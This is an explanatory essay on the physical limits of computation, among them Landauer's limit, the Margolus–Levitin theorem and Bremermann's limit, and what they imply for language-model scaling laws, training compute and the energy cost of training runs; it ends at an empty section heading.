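# Physical limits of computation and what they mean for machine learning

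## What a learning system uses, and which physical limits apply

The laws of physics limit how many operations a computer can perform each second with a given amount of energy, how little heat it can release, how fast one part can signal to another, and how much information it can hold. Physicists worked out most of these limits between the 1960s and the 1990s. The limits have since become of practical interest because much of the progress in machine learning has come from using more and more computation.

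A machine-learning system is a program that gets better at a task by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, to fit examples. The best-studied case is the large language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text.

### What training consumes

Training a language model means repeating one step many times. The computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total for a run is its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The run used 16,000 chips for 72 days,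 in an installation with 27 megawatts of power capacity.

Besides operations and energy, training uses memory, communication, data and time. At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one of those chips (Nvidia's H100). Meta therefore had to spread the model over many chips, which had to exchange intermediate results at every step. Each chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 16,000 of them could have done 10^26 FLOP in 72 days. The run achieved about 40 percent of that, and much of the shortfall in runs of this kind comes from chips waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from another chip. Training also draws on a finite supply of good text. Extra chips cannot always shorten training, because each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one.

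Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this by counting operations. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then computes how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many, or 4 more. For DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

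The rule omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in view. That work adds about n/(12d) of the rule's total, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width, or how many numbers represent one token inside it. With a width of 12,000, the omitted work is 1.4 percent of the rule's total at 2,000 tokens in view and about equal to it at 150,000.

What the compute buys is a lower loss. The loss is the model's average prediction error: take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over the text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from model size, data and training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion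 parameters and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

The constants in the 2022 paper were somewhat off because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted them, obtaining E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla itself, the refitted formula gives a penalty of 0.081 for limited size and 0.075 for limited data. On this fit, only about 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 was reducible.

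### Four kinds of physical limit

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can compute. Each step of computation moves the system to a state that a measurement could tell apart from the previous one. The Margolus–Levitin theorem shows that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/(4E) seconds for such a step, where h is Planck's constant. This allows at most about 6 × 10^33 steps per second per joule. The system must contain this energy but need not use it up. Bremermann's limit, an older estimate of the same kind, allows a kilogram of matter about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second.

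Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy that a machine must turn into heat when it erases a bit. This minimum is called Landauer's limit and is explained more fully below.

Relativity prevents any signal from traveling faster than light, which covers 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) explains that quantum entanglement, the usual suggested exception, does not get around this limit, because measuring one of two entangled particles conveys nothing until someone sends the result by ordinary means. A message across a 300-meter hall takes at least a microsecond, during which a one-gigahertz chip goes through a thousand cycles. Enough of these delays in a row create a latency wall, a training size beyond which a run takes too long no matter how many chips it uses.

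The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes, limits how much information a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius R with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, holds at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a ball 20 centimeters across, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. By comparison, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits.

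Compressing the kilogram lowers the bound, which shrinks with the radius. At 1.5 × 10^-27 meters, where the kilogram would become a black hole, the bound is about 4 × 10^16 bits, which a few hundred large hard disks could store. A real memory would reach its limit long before this, because ordinary thermodynamics sets a lower ceiling that depends on how many particles it contains and how many ways they can share its energy.

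### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that any operation that destroys information must release heat, at least kT ln 2 for each bit erased. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room:

1.38 × 10^-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

One watt would pay for erasing about 3.5 × 10^20 bits every second.

Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reset sets it to 0 in either case. The reset merges two logical states into one. Under the microscopic laws of physics, however, two different states of an isolated system always lead to two different later states, so the earlier state could in principle be recovered from the later one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore persist outside the memory, typically in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. The cell's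 entropy falls from k ln 2 (two equally likely states) to zero, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

States can merge without an explicit command to erase. An AND gate merges them because three of its four possible inputs give the output 0. Bennett (2011) points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a program also merges states when two of its branches rejoin at the same instruction. By the same reasoning, a computation that never merges states has no minimum heat output. Reversible computing avoids merging by giving every step an inverse. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge moved across a resistor without any loss of known information, and the heat released was far below kT ln 2.

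The philosophers John Earman and John Norton have objected that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy to fall. Bennett considers this the best of the objections and largely grants it. The dependence is reassuring for anyone who wants a limit on machines, because a computer that beat Landauer's limit would also break the second law. Bennett adds that the exported entropy usually leaves as heat but could in principle leave in another form.

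For half a century nobody could measure so little heat, until physicists in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern did so in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. The team stored one bit in the position of a glass bead two micrometers across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumping between two spots 10,000 times a second created two wells that could hold the bead, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and then raised the barrier again. They did this a few hundred times at each setting, starting equally often from each side, and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path.

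Slower erasure released less heat. The excess over the limit was roughly inversely proportional to the duration of the push. A 10-second push released about twice the minimum, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow one gave 0.72 kT, against a theoretical 0.693 kT. The measurement has some weaknesses. The average counted only the runs in which the bead ended up on the correct side, and the team estimated the heat from moving the barrier by simulation, at around a tenth of the limit, rather than measuring it. But *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) confirmed the prediction with a different kind of trap. The limit applies to the average, and single runs in the Lyon experiment sometimes fell below it when random collisions happened to push the bead the right way.

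### Fundamental, technological and economic limits

The speed, heat, signal and storage bounds above are fundamental limits, which follow from the laws of physics and apply to any device. A technological limit applies only to a given kind of device. For example, an H100 chip draws 700 watts to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 0.7 picojoules per operation, but no physical law requires that figure. According to Epoch AI, the number of operations such chips perform per joule grew by about 28 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. An economic limit depends on how much someone is willing to pay.

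In practice, the second and third kinds of limit have been the binding ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that electric power would allow a training run of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030 if a developer linked data centers across the United States. Chip production would allow 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, and the supply of data 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32. The group concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times the Llama run, was probably feasible, and that power would most likely be the first constraint to bind. That constraint comes from generating stations and grid connections, not from Landauer's limit. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

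### From a cap on compute to a cap on performance

All these limits apply to joules, seconds, bits and operations, not directly to learning. Finding out how a cap on compute affects a learner requires the scaling law as a function of compute alone.

Any compute budget C has a best split between parameters and tokens. Minimizing L while holding 6ND equal to C gives a reducible loss that falls as C^-γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both one third, γ is one sixth, because parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute, and each penalty shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter or token count.

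With an exponent of 1/6, doubling the compute removes only 11 percent of the reducible loss, and cutting that loss tenfold takes 10^6 times as much compute. Suppose some limit capped training compute at about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, which is a million times Chinchilla's and three times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. At the cap, the reducible loss would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.016, and the total loss from 1.97 to 1.83. A loss of 1.97 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens at each point. That number would fall to 6.25 at the cap and to 6.15 with unlimited compute.

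By the same arithmetic, if the true limit is a thousand times lower, the reducible loss at the cap is only about three times higher, so the cap's exact position matters less than it seems to.

The exponent comes from the 2022 runs, which several groups have since reanalyzed. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the curve with a small neural network instead of a formula. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derived an exponent of 1/6 from a theory of how such models learn, then checked it against the 2022 runs and against Farseer, a separate family of models from 2025.

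| Source | Basis | Exponent γ | Cut in reducible loss from 10^6 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | original fit, 2022 | 0.155 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | refit of the same runs, 2024 | 0.178 | 12-fold |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | same runs, no fixed formula, 2026 | 0.16 | 9-fold |
| Liu and Gore | theory, checked on the same runs and Farseer, 2026 | 0.167 | 10-fold |

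The agreement is good, but the four rows are weaker evidence than they may appear because they all rely on the same runs. Farseer is the independent check, but its exponent came from the theory, and the data were only found to be compatible with it.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier obtained a much smaller exponent, about 0.05, by fitting the total loss with no floor E. With that exponent, a millionfold increase in compute would halve the total loss, taking Chinchilla's from 1.97 to about 1, far below the floor estimated in later fits. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent more than twofold.

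Extending any of these curves by six orders of magnitude is risky. One famous extrapolation over four orders of magnitude did succeed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But in *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for every curve that fitted at least as well as the standard one. When they extended equally good curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. With an exponent of 1/6, even a factor of 146 in compute changes reducible loss by only a factor of 2.3. Uncertainty about the floor, E, may be a bigger problem. The 2022 fit put E at 1.69 and the refit put it at 1.82, a gap nearly as large as Chinchilla's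 entire reducible loss under the refit.

Researchers also disagree about whether better methods could change the exponent. Liu and Gore think the exponent follows from generic features of current models, so better architectures or data would change only the coefficients, which is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by a constant. The more common view is that exponents reflect statistical patterns in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found evidence for both views. Their small models showed scaling laws even on random walks with no such patterns, but the exponent for model size varied with the training data, from 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs to about 0.5 on real text. The disagreement matters because with γ at 1/3, the same millionfold increase would cut the reducible loss a hundredfold.

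Even a firm cap on loss would not determine what a learner can do. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 1.3 percent lower than that of Gopher, a DeepMind model trained with about the same compute but four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a token that decides whether an answer is right has no more weight than a comma. This loss also describes only the first stage of training. Later training on specific tasks, or more computation when the model answers, can raise its ability while its loss on ordinary text stays the same.

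Loss tracks something general, since Kaplan and colleagues found that when it fell on the training text, it fell in step on other kinds of text. But a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability, and on long tasks the gain can be large. If a task takes 1,000 steps in a row and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the whole task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the error rate is ten times lower, it succeeds more than one time in three.

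## Bremermann's limit and search by enumeration

In the early 1960s Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, was trying to make computers solve problems by imitating evolution. His programs started from a random candidate solution, changed it slightly, kept the change if the result scored better, and repeated. They often got stuck, and most interesting problems had too many candidates to try them all. To work out how many were too many, he looked for an upper limit on how much data any computer could process. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including the mass of its power supply. He counted a bit as processed when it was sent through a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

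### From mass to bits per second

The shortest derivation takes three steps. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram machine cannot put more energy than that into its signals. By Planck's relation E = hf, a signal of frequency f comes in packets of energy hf, so the highest frequency available is

f = mc²/h = (9.0 × 10^16 J) / (6.63 × 10^-34 J·s) ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 per second

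Finally, Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the capacity of a channel of bandwidth f as f × log2(1 + S/N), where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. If signal and noise are equal, the channel carries one bit per cycle, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann's figure is the same rate expressed per gram and rounded up.

Bremermann derived the limit mainly in another way, from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose a machine represents information by energy levels between zero and E. On his reading of the principle, telling apart two levels that differ by ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, so in a time t the machine can distinguish about n = Et/h levels. A single component with n levels above zero stores only log2(n + 1) bits. The best arrangement divides the energy among n two-level components, which together store n bits, so the rate is again E/h.

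Neither argument is a proof, as Bremermann acknowledged. The first gives no reason why signal and noise must be equal. The second relies on a reading of the uncertainty principle that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted in 1961, when they showed that a quick measurement of energy can also be precise. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) quotes Rolf Landauer's objection to publishing arguments of this type, which anyone can write on a napkin over lunch.

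### Transcomputational problems

Bremermann next imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had been running for the Earth's whole age. Using a mass of 6 × 10^27 grams and an age of 10 billion years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds, he calculated that it could have processed roughly 10^93 bits. The modern age of 4.5 billion years and the unrounded limit give about 10^92. He called problems that require processing more than 10^93 bits "transcomputational".

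Quite small problems can be transcomputational. Testing a circuit with 309 binary inputs by trying every combination requires 2^309 ≈ 1.04 × 10^93 tests, just over the threshold of 10^93. Checking every black-and-white pattern on an 18-by-18 grid also exceeds the threshold.

The number of combinations doubles with each input, so the threshold hardly depends on the exact limit, and a rough derivation was good enough for Bremermann's purpose. If his figure were a million times too low, the largest circuit that could be tested exhaustively would have only 20 more inputs.

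### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin derived a rigorous bound on how quickly an isolated quantum system can move from one state to an orthogonal one, meaning a state that a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is an example, since a reliable memory must keep the two values distinguishable.

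A quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy E_n and a weight p_n, where the weights add up to 1. Each component has a phase that rotates at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n exp(−iE_n t/ħ)

and the two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. The proof needs only one inequality from trigonometry, which holds for every x of zero or more:

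cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x = E_n t/ħ, multiplying by p_n and adding up the components gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level, and Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. The system therefore needs a time of at least h/(4E), and its rate cannot exceed 4E/h, or 6 × 10^33 steps per second per joule.

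A system in an equal superposition of two energy levels, 0 and 2E, reaches this rate by alternating between two states. Levitin and Toffoli proved in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that no other kind of state reaches it exactly, although others can come arbitrarily close. Margolus and Levitin also found that a system passing through a long series of different states can sustain at most half this rate, 2E/h.

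In 1945, Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm proved a similar bound based on the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. A system with a small average energy can have a very large spread, so this bound allowed it to change state very quickly. The 1998 theorem ruled that out. Bremermann's rough estimate of E/h turned out to be too strict by a factor of only two to four.

### The ultimate laptop

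Two years later, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one liter. He calculated that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass were available as energy. Parallel processing does not change this total, because dividing the energy among N logic gates makes each of them N times slower.

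Lloyd estimated the machine's memory from its maximum entropy, which is about 2 × 10^31 bits for 9 × 10^16 joules of radiation in a liter.

The same calculation gives a temperature of 590 million kelvins, about 40 times that of the Sun's center. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atomic nuclei and is not used for computing. The ultimate laptop has to release that energy, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, then confine the resulting fireball to one liter while controlling every particle in it.

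Cooling the laptop is just as hard, because even with reversible logic it must correct its errors, and each correction exports at least one bit of entropy. The hottest radiation the laptop can emit without changing its own temperature carries away enough entropy for only about one correction per ten billion operations. At that rate the laptop would emit 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and would have to replace its entire energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that it would need to run well below the maximum speed.

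He also gave a figure for matter that stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10^15 times a second through ordinary electromagnetic forces, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg gets the same switching rate from chemistry, because above about 10^15 changes a second, each change involves more energy than a molecular bond can withstand. This limit is more useful than the fireball's, though no one knows how to build a machine that comes near it.

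### Can a computer get around the theorem?

The theorem limits how fast a system can pass through distinguishable states. It limits the speed of computation only if each step ends in a new distinguishable state, an assumption that two physicists challenged in 2017.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer with a built-in step counter. The counter is in a superposition, a quantum combination of many values, spread over about as many steps as the program contains. This superposition moves along the program as a broad wave, carrying out the operations as it goes. A broad wave has little energy, and its state at each moment overlaps heavily with its state a moment before. The whole computation therefore passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many operations it includes. Idle steps at both ends ensure that the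 program hasn't begun when the wave starts and has very likely finished when someone reads the answer. In Jordan's worked example, the padded program is five times as long as the original and gives a finished result at least 88 percent of the time.

The number of operations per second per joule then grows without limit as programs get longer, but this does not mean that computers can be arbitrarily fast. If the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, Jordan's best design runs at a constant speed and needs less and less energy. To keep getting faster at constant energy, it would need ever-stronger forces. No one knows whether such a machine could tolerate noise.

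Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and suggests deriving a limit from the maximum density of components and the fact that signals between them cannot travel faster than light. If neighboring atoms are 10^-10 meters apart, light takes about 3 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them. If each atom performs one operation in that time, a kilogram containing 10^25 atoms could perform roughly 3 × 10^43 operations per second. For ordinary matter, this limit is stricter than the one Jordan removed.

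The other challenge uses a single qubit, the quantum version of a bit, which can point in any direction on a sphere. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) considers a machine that reads a long string of zeros and ones and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of ones is divided by 2n. A conventional machine keeps a running count and flips at least one bit for every 1 it reads. Sinitsyn's machine turns the qubit by 1/n of a half-turn for every 1, which takes 1/n of the energy of a complete flip in the same time. Measurement cannot reliably distinguish the positions in between, but the task only requires telling no turn from a half-turn at the end. Small errors in the rotations add up, and Sinitsyn estimated that a good trapped-ion qubit could handle about 10,000 symbols with a 10 percent chance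 of a wrong answer.

These examples show that energy alone does not limit every possible computation. They are of little use in present-day machine learning, because its chips store each intermediate number in ordinary bits that must be reliably 0 or 1.

### The distance to the limit

In 2009 Levitin estimated that computers would reach the quantum limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this extremely optimistic and doubted that Moore's law would last more than another 20 years. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), which reported both views, put the gap between a perfect quantum computer and the fastest processors of the day at a factor of 10^16 for the same energy. Closing that gap would take 53 doublings, or 80 years at one doubling every 18 months.

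The date depends heavily on which energy one counts. If an H100 with its heat sink weighs about a kilogram, and each of its 10^15 FLOP per second takes around 1,000 single-bit operations, the chip is slower than Lloyd's laptop by a factor of 5 × 10^32. Closing that gap at the same pace would take about 160 years. Aaronson's objection applies even more strongly to this longer period, because Moore's law describes what engineers have achieved and no physical principle sustains it. By 2009, heat was already forcing manufacturers to add processor cores instead of making each core faster.

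A training run of 10^27 FLOP, 25 times the size of the Llama 3.1 run, would take 100,000 H100s about 290 days at the efficiency Meta achieved. With 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, the run comes to 10^30 operations. At its maximum rate, the ultimate laptop would finish them in 2 × 10^-21 seconds, and Lloyd's kilogram of solid matter would take 10^-10 seconds. Light takes 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross a 10-centimeter machine, so signal delays would limit the speed long before the quantum limit did.

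Data would run out as well. In 20 microseconds the solid kilogram could do 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the most training compute that Epoch AI thought the supply of data would allow by 2030.

A gap this large can suggest that hardware has enormous room to improve. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, take the inefficiency of today's machines as a sign that human-level AI will come from new kinds of computer rather than from scaling up current ones. They point out that each logic gate in a conventional chip moves millions of electrons, while quantum computers can reach the Margolus–Levitin rate for the energy used in their gates. This is a good reason to expect better hardware, but it does not show that larger versions of current systems will fail, because an inefficient machine can still succeed if someone pays for the electricity it uses.

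### Why enumeration fails and learning can succeed

Bremermann used his limit to argue that faster machines would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities by trying every one. He wrote, "We must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks."

Bremermann's own experiments showed how hard such tricks were to find. He and a programmer, S. Salaff, used simulated evolution to solve systems of linear equations. With about ten unknowns or fewer, the program got close to the answer in a few minutes if the system was well conditioned, meaning that the score was about equally sensitive to changes in every direction. Otherwise it stopped at what he called a point of stagnation, where no single change helps. Suppose two switches score 1/2 when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. A program that starts with both off, flips one switch at a time and keeps only improvements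 will never turn both on. Changing several switches at once can avoid this, but the number of combinations then explodes again.

Bremermann then tried "mating", in which the program combined several stuck solutions and let the results evolve further. This helped little with linear equations. It worked better on linear programming, the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints, but only with four variables or fewer. With eight variables, the whole population drifted to one edge of the allowed region and got stuck there. George Dantzig's simplex method already solved such problems by exploiting their geometry.

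Engineers can also use the structure of the 309-input circuit to avoid a transcomputational search. Suppose the circuit computes the final carry when two 154-bit numbers and an initial carry are added. The usual design is a chain of 154 identical stages, each with three inputs and therefore eight possible cases. An engineer can check all the stages in 154 × 8 = 1,232 tests and then prove that a chain of correct stages gives the correct carry.

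Games are a better test of learning because nobody can write down their structure so neatly. Bremermann's example was chess, which has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. But many sequences lead to the same position, and there are only about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, far below his threshold. Go is a stronger example because it has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, too many for Bremermann's Earth-sized computer to list.

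In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before. At about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulated continuations a move, it examined at most about 2 × 10^12 positions in training, or roughly one in 10^158 of Go's legal positions. This was enough because similar positions tend to have similar best moves, so a neural network trained on some positions can judge others it has never seen.

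AlphaGo Zero did not solve Go, though. A complete enumeration would prove which move is best in every position. A trained program makes good guesses, which can fail in unfamiliar positions. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another superhuman program, using an unusual encircling strategy that a computer search had found.

Language models depend on structure in a similar way. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which could be set in about 10^(2 × 10^12) ways. Training avoids searching through these settings because the error changes smoothly as the parameters change. The backward pass finds the best direction for a small change in all 405 billion parameters at once, whereas Bremermann's programs had to test each change separately.

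A well-designed cipher removes this advantage. The Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key (AES-256) has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys. That is below the transcomputational threshold, and an Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's limit could try them all in about two minutes if each key took one operation. But Lloyd's kilogram of solid matter would need 10^37 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

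No known learning method helps the attacker. If a guessed key is wrong in a single bit, the decrypted text looks as random as if every bit were wrong, so a learner can't use wrong guesses to find better ones. An attack published in 2011 reduced the work by a factor of only about three. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, a search method that doesn't require the problem to have any structure, to cut the number of steps to its square root, about 3 × 10^38. These steps must run in sequence, which would take 10^22 years at a billion steps per second.

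AES-256 has structure, since its complete description fits in a short document. Attackers don't know how to use that structure without the key, but nobody has proved that it can't be done. We therefore can't tell from the number of possibilities whether a problem that looks hopeless by enumeration is easy, like the adding circuit, or out of reach, like the cipher.

Bremermann was right about enumeration, but he distinguished too sharply between better methods and more computation. One H100 is roughly ten billion times faster than a large computer of 1962. That speedup lets a brute-force test of a circuit cover only 33 more inputs, since each input doubles the number of cases. But it cuts a language model's reducible loss by a factor of 46 if that loss falls with the 1/6 power of compute.

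## The energy of a training run compared with Landauer's limit

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about twice the size of the largest publicly known run, which according to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many leading models take far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Larger runs are probably coming. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next big run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

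### From erased bits to kilowatt-hours

Landauer's limit applies to erased bits, so the calculation needs an estimate of how many bits one FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, consider arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An addition or multiplication takes in two such numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10. At room temperature a joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures, and therefore for 3 × 10^19 FLOP:

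10^27 FLOP ÷ (3 × 10^19 FLOP/J) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 J ≈ 9 kWh

An electric car uses that much in about 50 kilometers. (Without the rounding, the answer is 8 kWh.) For current chips, Davidson and colleagues use a round figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule:

10^27 FLOP ÷ (10^13 FLOP/J) = 10^14 J ≈ 28 GWh

A one-gigawatt power station takes 28 hours to produce this, and it is three million times the minimum.

The figure of 10^13 operations per joule overstates the chips' efficiency. Nvidia's B200, which reached data centers around the start of 2025, has a rated peak of 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10^12 per joule. At that rate the run would take 62 GWh. The rating also applies only if the chip never waits for data, and it excludes the energy used by everything else in the building.

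Figures for a whole site give a more realistic total. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the site could do about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 40 percent of peak, which Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the run would last about ten days and use 230 GWh, or 25 million times Landauer's limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $23 million.

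### Precision and the number of erasures

Lower precision reduces both the energy a chip uses and the minimum set by Landauer's limit. The table compares the B200's rated efficiency with that limit in four number formats, scaling the estimate of 10 erasures for 8-bit numbers in proportion to the number of bits.

| Number format | B200, FLOP per joule | Energy for 10^27 FLOP | Bits erased per FLOP | Energy at Landauer's limit | Gap |
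|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^12 | 31 GWh | 5 | 4 kWh | 8 million |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^12 | 62 GWh | 10 | 8 kWh | 8 million |
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^12 | 123 GWh | 20 | 16 kWh | 8 million |
| 32-bit | 7.5 × 10^10 | 3,700 GWh | 40 | 32 kWh | 120 million |

From 4 to 16 bits the gap stays the same, because the chip's energy and the minimum both double when the number of bits doubles. The gap jumps at 32 bits because Nvidia devotes most of the B200's arithmetic circuits to the short formats that machine learning uses, and few to 32-bit numbers. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way around this on the closely related GB200. The method splits each 32-bit number into three 16-bit pieces and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other. On large matrices, these nine small multiplications together were about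 40 percent more energy-efficient than one native 32-bit multiplication. The native circuits drew less power but took more than twice as long.

The number of erasures per FLOP matters more than the precision, and it depends on how a machine does its arithmetic. A conventional circuit overwrites the output of every gate at every step. If one operation takes about 1,000 steps and each erases a bit, the run's minimum energy rises from 8 kWh to 800 kWh, and the B200's gap at 8 bits shrinks to a factor of about 80,000.

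The count could also be much lower. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that most of a neural network's work is linear, multiplying inputs by fixed numbers and adding the results. A physical system such as light passing through glass can do this without erasing information. On this account, the network has to erase information only when an artificial neuron switches on or off, and then at most one bit per neuron. A neuron with 12,000 inputs takes 24,000 FLOP, so the minimum for 10^27 FLOP in such neurons would be only 120 joules. This is probably too low, because the usual switching rule replaces every negative number with zero and so loses its size as well as its sign. Tkachenko's bound also covers only running a trained network, not training it.

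### Where the rest of the energy goes

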